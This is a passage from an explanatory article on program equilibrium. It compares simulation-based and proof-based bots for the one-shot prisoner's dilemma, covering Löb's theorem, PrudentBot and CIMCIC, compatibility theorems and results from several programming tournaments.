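| 0 or later | 100% | 100% |
| 1 or later | 20% | 100% |
| 2 or later | 19.8% | 1% |
| 3 or later | 19.6% | 0.99% |

Both probabilities then fall by 1% of their value at each further step. If the government is always a dictatorship, every citizen detects it and the government is overthrown. If it is a dictatorship only from time step 1 onwards, each citizen detects this with probability 1%, so at least one evades taxes in about 63% of games. The government is still a democracy in 80% of games, and it then loses 10 from those evasions. On average it loses about 4.8.

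A citizen who always evades gains 1 about 80% of the time but loses 10 when the government detects it, and so loses about 1.2 on average. A citizen who evades only from time step 2 onwards evades in just 1% of games but causes a dictatorship in nearly 20%. Even the loss of 0.1 that a dictatorship imposes on honest taxpayers is then enough to outweigh the gain from evading. These distributions show that the theorem doesn't rule out a democracy in which everyone pays, but Cooper and colleagues give no programs that would sustain one.

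## Meeting programs written differently, including proof-based ones

Most of the equilibria discussed so far assume that the players agreed on a design and that at most one of them deviates from it. Players who write their programs separately may choose different designs. One program might simulate its opponent while the opponent looks for proofs about it, or two simulating programs might use different values of ε.

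### Treating equal behavior equally

In this literature, a robust program treats two opponents alike if they behave alike. Cooper and colleagues count this robustness among the main advantages of simulation. An ε-grounded bot receives only its opponents' actions, so it cannot react to how their code is written.

Barasz and colleagues define "behavioral" exactly for programs that reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. Two programs are behaviorally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they take the same action against it. A program is behavioral if PA proves that it takes the same action against any two equivalent opponents. CliqueBot fails this test because adding a space to its opponent's source code can change its action.

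DefectBot passes the test because it treats everyone the same, so a designer must want more than equal treatment. A robust program should also cooperate with a wide range of opponents, including some that behave slightly differently than expected. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld considers an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time and doubts that anyone can say in general how much to punish it, because the answer depends on the game.

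He gives this as a reason the papers don't formally define robustness as a solution concept. When he and his coauthors presented their work at the AAAI conference, a game theorist found the omission strange. Researchers still argue for robustness case by case, by checking which programs cooperate with which.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

The main alternative to simulation is the proof-based FairBot:

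```
proof-based FairBot (opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(this_program) = C": return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If PA proves only true statements, this program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It therefore loses nothing to DefectBot, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot loses a little.

Two of these programs cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is harder to work out. Each program's search for a proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them at first gave the right answer with a valid argument.

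The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems such as PA. The theorem states that, for any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P.

Suppose two people write proof-based FairBots in different styles, and call the programs A and B.

1. If PA proves that B cooperates with A, then A finds the proof and cooperates. The same holds with A and B exchanged.
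2. So if PA proves that both programs cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. PA can prove step 2, because it follows directly from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

These steps don't require A and B to have the same text. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems contain a common core strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which a FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and another that assumes PA is inconsistent still cooperate with each other.

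The outcome depends on which action the programs look for. If "cooperate" and "defect" were swapped throughout the code, the same four steps would show that both programs defect. Filan compares the proof to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the designer must set up to produce the good outcome. Simulating programs are similarly sensitive, since two copying programs that start with D always defect against each other.

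A program that behaves like FairBot may not be treated like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which contains FairBot's text and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent. But if the opponent cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, JustBot cooperates and gets 0, because the opponent defects against it.

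### Limiting the search

No algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists, so the proof-based FairBot above is not strictly a program. Critch (2019) replaced it with a version that checks every proof of up to *k* characters and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of this version cooperate if *k* is large enough.

This requires a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose *p*(*k*) is the statement that two copies with search limit *k* cooperate. PA can prove, for all *k* at once, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Critch shows that PA then proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. When *k* is large enough, the programs can find this proof within their limit, because it consists mainly of a general argument of fixed length and the number *k*, which takes only about log *k* characters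 to write.

Critch proves that the two programs cooperate even if their limits differ, as long as both are above a common threshold. The result covers any two programs that cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates. Each program must also search through longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer, since proofs about longer programs tend to be longer.

The theorem doesn't give the threshold. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding it as an open problem and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, then recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) writes out the theory in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, the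 paper's theorem includes that dependence as a condition.

Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when a proof-based FairBot meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Their transposition argument runs roughly as follows when both programs have the same search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so a proof that the mirror image cooperates would become an equally long proof that FairBot defects. But FairBot would find the first proof and cooperate, so the second proof's conclusion would be false. Neither proof can therefore exist within the limit. FairBot defects by default and earns 4, while the mirror image cooperates by default and gets 0.

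### Two variants

Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a variant called CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement "if this program cooperates, the opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC meets an exact copy, both halves of that statement describe the same code with the same input, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. An extra space in the copy makes the proof only slightly harder. CIMCIC is also safe from exploitation, because when it cooperates, the statement it has proved guarantees that the opponent cooperates too.

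PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second condition is meant to stop it from cooperating with programs that cooperate with every opponent.

PrudentBot's second test needs a stronger proof system than its first. A proof-based FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot unless it finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. That conclusion is false, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent). PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. If it used PA for both tests, it wouldn't cooperate with copies of itself.

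### When a proof search meets a simulation

Oesterheld proved in 2022 that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other. The argument has the same form as the one for two proof-based programs:

1. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies what it has simulated.
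3. So if PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. PA can prove this by following the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. The proof-based FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot copies it.

Oesterheld explains the result by noting that playing against the ε-grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy. The proof-based program can establish this from the rule the opponent follows, though not from the opponent's text.

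A proof in PA can handle a program that acts at random by treating the random list as an input. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright on some lists and simulates its opponent on the rest, so the proof only has to consider these two cases. At most one simulation occurs, because the proof-based FairBot doesn't simulate anything. The proof therefore doesn't have to show that two ε-grounded FairBots halt with probability 1, which would be harder.

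Step 2, with CIMCIC in place of the proof-based FairBot, is the kind of statement CIMCIC tries to prove, so it finds a proof and cooperates without even needing Löb's theorem.

Oesterheld combined these results with earlier ones about pairs of proof-based programs. The full theorem covers four programs: the proof-based FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a version of PrudentBot that works with randomised opponents. This PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is at most 1 − ε, then any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium.

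Each pair is an equilibrium because no program can earn more than 3 against any of the four. The proof-based programs never cooperate with a defector, and the ε-grounded FairBot makes defecting unprofitable on average when ε is at most 2/3. CliqueBot does not reach mutual cooperation with any of them.

The theorem shows that two programmers can use different methods and different code and still get 3 each in the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't cover every program that a programmer might call cooperative. For instance, the mirror image of FairBot defects against its own copies.

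### PrudentBot's threshold

The condition on θ matters because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. With ε = 0.05, it defects against DefectBot 95% of the time. The table shows how this FairBot does against versions of PrudentBot with different requirements.

| PrudentBot requires defection against DefectBot | Requirement met? | PrudentBot's payoff | ε-grounded FairBot's payoff |
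|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% of the time | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| at least 95% of the time | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| at least 99% of the time | No | 1.15 | 0.95 |

In the last row, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot usually copies it, so the result is the same as against DefectBot. Both players would be better off if PrudentBot were less strict. (In the middle row, the requirement is exactly 1 − ε. Oesterheld's Proposition 10 places this case among the failures, but its proof and the main theorem both imply cooperation, as does PrudentBot's code, which asks for "at least" θ.)

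The designer of the simulating program could also solve the problem by lowering ε. To satisfy a PrudentBot that requires a 99% chance of defection, ε must be at most 0.01, which means averaging at least 99 nested simulations against a copy. If PrudentBot requires certain defection, no positive ε is small enough. Two programmers who have never spoken could easily choose incompatible values, even though each of their programs cooperates with its own copies.

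### What each method needs from the opponent's code

A simulating program must be able to run its opponent, while a proof-based program must be able to reason about it. Cooper and colleagues base their objection to proofs about large neural networks on this difference.

Suppose player 2 submits a neural network that always cooperates, but there is no proof of this of manageable length. The ε-grounded FairBot runs the network and copies its cooperation, so both players get 3. The proof-based FairBot finds no proof and defects, so player 2 gets 0. Player 2 would then do better to submit DefectBot, and the players lose the chance to cooperate. Filan concludes that a program meant to meet proof-based programs should be easy to prove things about, which discourages complicated code.

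A proof can cover every random list at once, whereas one simulation of an opponent that acts at random shows only one of its possible actions. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", since running a program is a way of proving what it does, which is true of a single run with a given list.

The two methods therefore respond very differently to an opponent that almost always cooperates. Suppose an opponent cooperates 99% of the time. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with it slightly more than 99% of the time, and both players average about 2.98. Because the opponent sometimes defects, the proof-based FairBot can't prove that it always cooperates, and so defects every time. The opponent then averages 0.01. A designer could make the program less strict by having it look for a proof that the opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability,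 as PrudentBot does for defection, but would then have to choose that probability.

Levine notes that a proof search with a fixed limit either succeeds or fails, whereas a program facing unfamiliar code may need degrees of confidence. He points to logical induction, which assigns something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Filan likewise sees the proof-based programs as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, though these beliefs may not literally be proofs. He says he doesn't know whether an equivalent of Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

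### What the methods cost

In complaining about wasted simulations, Filan compared about 1/ε calls with the search for a single proof, whose length doesn't depend on ε. But that search can still take a great deal of computation, and nobody has calculated how long it must be for standard proof systems.

The proof search also takes longest when it fails. Critch's FairBot has to try every possible proof up to its limit before it defects against DefectBot. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of exactly 100 characters. A program that also looked for a proof that the opponent defects could stop once it found one, but it might find no proof either way. The ε-grounded FairBot needs at most one short simulation against DefectBot.

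Oesterheld's proposed compiler for skipping the chain of simulations would partly combine the two methods. Filan pointed out that such a compiler is in effect checking for a proof. Oesterheld agreed, but compared it to existing compilers, which recognise particular patterns in code without searching for proofs in general.

Filan also suggested a program that tries to prove that its opponent cooperates and simulates the opponent only if it finds no proof. This program would still cooperate with a proof-based FairBot. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the combined program does too, whether it finds a proof, acts without simulating (with probability ε) or copies the opponent's simulated action. Step 2 of Oesterheld's argument requires only this, so the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

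### Agreeing on a proof system

The proof-based FairBot is fairly tolerant of differences between proof systems, but PrudentBot is less so. Suppose player 2 submits a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. To show that this FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot would have to rule out a PA+1 proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates, which requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot's second test uses only PA+1, which can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects, and so does player 2's program, even though both search for proofs that would lead them to cooperate.

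A designer can reduce this risk by giving PrudentBot a much stronger proof system for its second test. Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot then cooperates with more programs and is no less safe. But someone else could always use a stronger system than the one the designer chose. In the interview, Filan describes this as a need to coordinate on proof systems, since a program that uses too strong a system becomes hard for others to prove things about.

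The ε-grounded FairBot doesn't cause this difficulty, because PA alone can prove how often it defects against DefectBot. The proof only has to follow one simulation of a program that always returns D.

### Which payoffs each method can reach

Simulation-based and proof-based programs can both achieve mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. For other games, researchers know much more about simulation. When Oesterheld wrote his 2022 note, none of the robust approaches was enough to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players. Cooper and colleagues have since largely closed that gap for simulating programs, if the programs share randomness.

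No paper has proved a comparable result for proof-based programs, but Oesterheld says in the interview that he is "pretty sure" they could achieve the full folk theorem with shared randomness, probably by combining proofs with ε-grounding.

One obstacle is that many games have several good outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer only has to make the program look for a proof of cooperation. In the game where two players try to match on *a* or *b*, one designer's program might look for a proof of *a* and the other's for a proof of *b*. Barasz and colleagues observe that the natural extensions of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving those problems. They also leave open how three or more proof-based programs would divide a prize that any majority could claim.

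Players who use simulating programs also have to choose among outcomes. The folk theorem shows that agreed policies can enforce a given outcome, but they still have to settle on that outcome and write policies that lead to it.

### What the many-player programs give up

The many-player ε-grounded bots can enforce more outcomes than the original two-player ones, but their folk theorem assumes that everyone uses the same ε and the same random numbers. Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate even if their values of ε differ, as long as both are in the permitted range, and they don't need a shared list of random numbers.

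Bots with different values of ε still halt, but they no longer correspond exactly to a repeated game. The size of the discrepancy depends on how far apart the values are. For example, in the matching game with a shared list, the programs might choose *a* at even time steps and *b* at odd ones, with ε = 0.1 for player 1 and 0.12 for player 2. Five times out of six, the first number below 0.12 is also below 0.1, and the time steps agree. Otherwise, player 1's program keeps reading the list, and the two players match slightly less than half the time.

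| Player 1's ε | Player 2's ε | How often they match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 74% |

A policy that punished every departure from the schedule could make things worse. Player 1's program would sometimes see player 2's program choose *a* in a round meant for *b*, and would treat this as a deviation even though it resulted from a difference in ε. Under grim trigger, it would then punish for the rest of the imaginary game. Oesterheld expects that players in practice would aim for some compromise and punish departures from it only mildly, as people do in real repeated interactions. Such policies should cope better with small differences in ε.

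Using different random sources has a more serious effect. Filan raised the possibility that two players might use different public sources of random numbers. Oesterheld first answered that the programs would halt at the point where both sequences gave the signal to stop, but he later corrected this in a note in the transcript. Each program halts as usual, but the two simulate different repeated games, so the result is the same as with private randomness. The three pirates, for example, could no longer enforce equal sharing by simulation, although players in additively separable games would lose nothing.

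Oesterheld's compatibility theorem covers only the original two-player bot, but its reasoning extends to some newer bots. Suppose a many-player bot plays a two-player prisoner's dilemma against a proof-based FairBot, and defects only if its record contains a defection. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the bot cooperates at time step 0 and, by induction, at every later step. This again establishes step 2 of the argument. Because the bot never halts on lists with no number below ε, the proof-based FairBot would have to accept a proof that leaves them out, but such lists come up with probability zero.

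## Unconditional cooperators and tournament tests

The four programs in Oesterheld's compatibility theorem cooperate with one another, but they don't all treat CooperateBot the same way. PrudentBot defects against it and earns 4. The ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CooperateBot's cooperation, so it always cooperates and earns 3.

### How much the missed point matters

In the interview, Filan calls this "pretty sad", since most things in the world are not strategic at all. Oesterheld gives the example of a rock with the word "cooperate" on it. Filan adds that people often enter bad programs in contests for small prizes, and that a good program should exploit those programs. Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in such a contest do nothing useful, and agrees that an entrant who wants to win should mostly try to exploit them.

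Trying to exploit CooperateBots can lower a program's payoff if it sometimes misidentifies its opponent. Defecting against a CooperateBot gains 1, while starting mutual defection with a program that would have cooperated loses 2. If 30% of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest cooperate conditionally, checking for CooperateBots raises the average payoff as long as the check misidentifies fewer than about 21% of the conditional cooperators. If only 5% are CooperateBots, the limit is about 2.6%.

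### The ladder

Oesterheld replies that a CooperateBot may be one of several programs its author could have submitted. Suppose the other player picks at random from a numbered series like the ranked programs suggested for LessWrong's 2013 contest. Program 0 is CooperateBot, and each later program copies how its opponent treats the program before it. A program that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 if the other player has picked program 0, but loses 3 if the other player has picked program 1.

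Let *w*ₖ be the probability of rung *k*. Cooperating with rung *k* is worthwhile if

3*w*ₖ₊₁ ≥ *w*ₖ.

If each rung is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below, this becomes 3(1 − ε) ≥ 1, the same condition as for the ε-grounded FairBot. At ε = 0.1, rung 0 has probability 0.1 and rung 1 has probability 0.09. Defecting only against CooperateBot gains 0.1 and loses 0.27 on average.

The argument that cooperation unravels on such a ladder considers each rung separately, after the opposing program has read which rung it faces. But a player who chooses a program before the draw has to consider its effect on every rung.

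The strength of Oesterheld's reply depends on how common the higher rungs are. In this game, one rung-1 program for every three CooperateBots is enough to cancel the gain from exploiting them. Nobody builds higher rungs for a rock. Filan raises the case of a water bottle, whose designers did think about how people would use it, but Oesterheld sees no reason to expect anyone to simulate how a program treats one. He would be much more suspicious of a CooperateBot from someone who had published on program equilibrium than of one from a newcomer.

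*Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, which announced the 2013 contest, gave an unconditional cooperator (rung 1) as its sample entry. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* includes a comment from an entrant who removed a test that would have let their program exploit CooperateBots, for fear that "justicebots" would defect in response. The entrant regretted removing it because three CooperateBots had been entered.

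### Trying a defection

Tit for tat also cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and Oesterheld notes that people still consider it a reasonable strategy. In a repeated game, a player can test whether an opponent cooperates unconditionally by defecting once, perhaps in round 20, and watching for a response. Filan would defect at random times and be slightly more forgiving, in case the other player is running the same test.

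A two-player ε-grounded bot has no later round in which to see how its opponent responds to a defection. The many-player bots could test this in their imaginary repeated game. For example, a bot could defect in round 2 and cooperate in round 3. From round 4 onwards, it would defect if the opponent cooperated in round 3, and cooperate otherwise. At ε = 0.1, this bot averages 3.82 against CooperateBot. Against tit for tat it averages 2.85 instead of 3, because the test sometimes falls in or just before the real round. Against grim trigger it averages 0.66, because it keeps cooperating with an opponent that defects forever after the test. Two copies would also need a special rule for round 2, when both defect. Otherwise each would see the other cooperate in round 3, so both would defect from round 4 onwards.

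### Checks before the simulation

Oesterheld suggests a simpler remedy, which is to start the ε-grounded FairBot with a check that makes it defect if the opponent is a CooperateBot or never reads its own opponent's code. This check requires no simulation, and copies of the FairBot pass because they run the code they receive. But an unconditional cooperator also passes if it reads its opponent's code and ignores the result, and no algorithm can detect this in every case.

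Oesterheld regards such conditions as tricks that might help win a tournament. Filan worries that programmers would write their checks differently and that one program would misjudge another.

A program can also simulate its opponent against DefectBot and defect if the opponent cooperates. This is PrudentBot's second test, with a simulation in place of a proof. It detects CooperateBot, but it can also lead the program to defect against an ε-grounded program, which sometimes cooperates with DefectBot.

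With a single trial, the misfires are disastrous. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it runs one trial, defects if the opponent cooperated with DefectBot, and copies the opponent if not. When two copies meet, each trial returns C with probability ε. The probability *x* that a copy cooperates therefore satisfies

*x* = ε + (1 − ε)²*x*, and so *x* = 1/(2 − ε).

The copies cooperate only slightly more than half the time, and even less often when ε is lowered. The misfires are as frequent as the outright cooperation that is supposed to start the chain.

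Repeating the trial solves most of the problem, if the program defects only when the opponent cooperates with DefectBot every time.

| Trials against DefectBot | Copies cooperate, ε = 0.1 | Copies cooperate, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 99.99% |

The extra trials add little run time, because DefectBot answers immediately and none of them starts a long chain.

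However, a program that defects only against DefectBot's exact text would pass the test, although almost any other program could safely exploit it. Oesterheld thinks it natural to assume that an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot isn't strategic, but says that checking for such cooperation is quite different from asking whether one's own defection would make the opponent defect.

### "Would it still cooperate if I defected?"

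Before looking for a reason to cooperate, a proof-based program can search for a proof of the statement "if this program defects, the opponent cooperates", and defect if it finds one. The proof is easy against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Filan points out that the "if" is then no longer hypothetical, because the program really does defect. An exact copy must take the same action as the program, so the program can't safely conclude that the copy would cooperate if it defected.

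Oesterheld sees a difficulty when such programs analyse one another, because one program may have to prove that the other's first search fails. That proof requires a stronger proof system, as does PrudentBot's second test.

It is hard even to specify a simulation that tests whether the opponent would still cooperate if this program defected. The opponent receives source code, so running it on this program's code shows only how it treats the program as written. If the simulator substitutes code that always defects, the opponent may be responding to the new code itself. Filan considers overwriting this program's action where the opponent stores it in memory, but calls this "very hacky" and doubts that it is the right approach. Testing the opponent's response to both cooperation and defection would also take two simulations, which the two-player design doesn't allow.

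Oesterheld suggests changing the rules so that programs can run but not read each other. A program could then replace every call the opponent makes to it with a fixed action and see what the opponent does.

### A failed attempt to edit the opponent

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a similar substitution on source code. It aims to avoid nested simulation by testing whether an opponent is "nice", meaning that it won't exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. A program would cooperate with nice opponents and defect against all others.

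An opponent can easily recognise when it is being tested against CooperateBot, so the post considers editing the opponent's code instead. The edit replaces each call to the testing program with C, and the testing program then checks whether the edited code can still return D. The ε-grounded FairBot passes because both of its lines now return C.

If the edit replaces too many calls, a hostile program can exploit it. The post gives the example of an opponent that cooperates only if the testing program cooperates with DefectBot. The testing program defects against DefectBot, so this opponent defects in the real game. But if the edit also replaces that call with C, the opponent appears nice. The post therefore replaces only calls that return the testing program's move against the opponent itself. It would also have to forbid opponents from renaming or copying the code they receive, since they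 could hide such calls that way.

The testing program still fails its own test, because it inspects its opponent and never runs it. There is nothing for the edit to replace, the analysis reaches no answer, and two copies defect against each other. Allowing opponents to inspect edited code would admit programs that edit their opponent to always defect and then respond to the edited version.

The other problem is that a nice opponent may fail to recognise the testing program. BudgetBot, which defects if its simulation takes more than a second, passes because the edit removes the slow simulation. In the real game it may run out of time and defect against a program that cooperates with it. The post ends with the question of whether any testable property would rule out both exploitation and this kind of failure.

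CooperateBot also passes the test, so a working version would still have earned 3 against it. Inserting D instead of C would test whether an opponent cooperates even when it faces defection, but two copies playing each other would still have no calls to replace.

### The 2013 contest

Alex Mennen organised the LessWrong contest, in which 21 Scheme programs each played every other program once. Two cooperators scored 2 each and two defectors scored 1 each, while a lone defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Each program had ten seconds to return a move. If it ran out of time, it was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if it had faced a defector.

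The top three entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner scored 39, one point less than each program would have scored if all had cooperated. It was designed to defect 80% of the time but defected in 19 of its 20 games. It had about a 7% chance of cooperating at most once. One commenter later reran the whole contest 100 times, and the rankings changed considerably.

| Entry | Official score | Average of 100 repeats |
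|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with CooperateBots, otherwise waits 9 seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Mimic with an extra check, which defected in every official game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Random, defects 80% of the time (winner) | 39 | 34.95 |
| Large simulating program that cooperates with CooperateBots | 34 | 34.37 |
| Two programs that cooperate half the time | 36 and 38 | 32.48 and 32.03 |
| Two trials against DefectBot, then mimics | 23 | 26.43 |
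| Three CooperateBots | 24, 26 and 28 | about 26.1 |
| Looks for words such as "quine" in the opponent's code | 20 | 24.24 |

The averages suggest that defecting was the better policy in this pool. Most of the programs that cooperated with the always-defecting mimic would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. The mimic's author had expected many more mimics and had added the check to make the mimic defect against programs that didn't properly simulate their opponents.

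CooperateBots earned about 26 points, so on average about 13 of their 20 opponents cooperated with them. The large simulating program cooperated with all three, partly to trick other programs that might test whether it did. If no other program had responded, defecting against them would have added 3 points and raised its average to 37.37, the highest in the table. The program that ran trials against DefectBot did little better than the CooperateBots, but its author had hastily cut it down because of technical faults, so its score is weak evidence about the test.

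The keyword program shows that text matching can fail badly. It cooperated with the always-defecting mimic because that program's code contained "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words it looked for.

The nine-second wait exploited the time limit. An opponent that tried to simulate this entry more than once could run out of time and score 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. The delay gained the entry no points directly but lowered rivals' scores, which helps in a contest that rewards only the highest total. Several commenters objected that this turns the prisoner's dilemma into a different game.

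### Later tests

Another LessWrong member ran a follow-up in 2014, with 100-round games and programs that could simulate each other. One of the joint winners played tit for tat against opponents that simulated it and tried to exploit the rest. It identified simulators by running each opponent against a program that deliberately used up the time limit. Only three opponents did not simulate, and that program's author concluded that ordinary tit for tat would have done about as well.

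Oesterheld tested the ε-grounded FairBot in a 2018 write-up, *Testing ϵGroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*. It includes a version of the bot that reconstructs its own source code, written in the same family of languages as the 2013 entries. Oesterheld's 2022 note cites the write-up for that code but gives no scores.

### 240 characters and one second

The prediction-market site Manifold hosted a contest with much tighter limits, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, in which entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each pair played between 1 and 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in 2013, and the organiser averaged the scores per round. A program that crashed or took longer than one second lost the whole tournament.

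These rules eliminated 20 of the 62 submissions, eight of them for syntax errors. The organiser removed another "for daring to simulate bot 42". Simulating an unknown program was risky because a single slow answer meant disqualification.

A simulator still won, with 85 points. It was the only program to beat the 84 points each would have got if all had cooperated. CooperateBot came last with 42, DefectBot got 57 and tit for tat got 66. The winner simulated the opponent's current move, then added two defections of its own to the history and simulated the next two moves. This came close to testing whether the opponent cooperated unconditionally, which is hard to do in a one-shot game. If the opponent cooperated at first and defected after each defection, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected, unless it was playing itself.

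This worked because the opponent's input included a history, which the winner could alter. The winner also gave the simulated opponent the code of tit for tat in place of its own, so an opponent that simulated that code would get a quick answer. Some entries tried to detect simulation from the name of the function running them, so the winner avoided the contest's standard function and built its own.

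Filan, who came third, recalls many entries that searched for a piece of text that meant "I will cooperate", and thinks such shortcuts are better than nothing when a program can do little computation. One entry cooperated if the opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. Two other entries were grim trigger programs that behaved identically, but one contained a redundant "1 &&", which put "r = 1" in its code. The text matcher therefore cooperated with that one and defected against the other. The text matcher scored 55, well above CooperateBot but slightly below DefectBot.

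Some entries recognised particular opponents by their identification numbers and cooperated only with those. According to the winner's analysis, these accomplices accounted for most of the gaps between the leading programs, though removing the points they contributed would not have changed the order of the top five. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit one serious program and two accomplices, and bet on the serious one.
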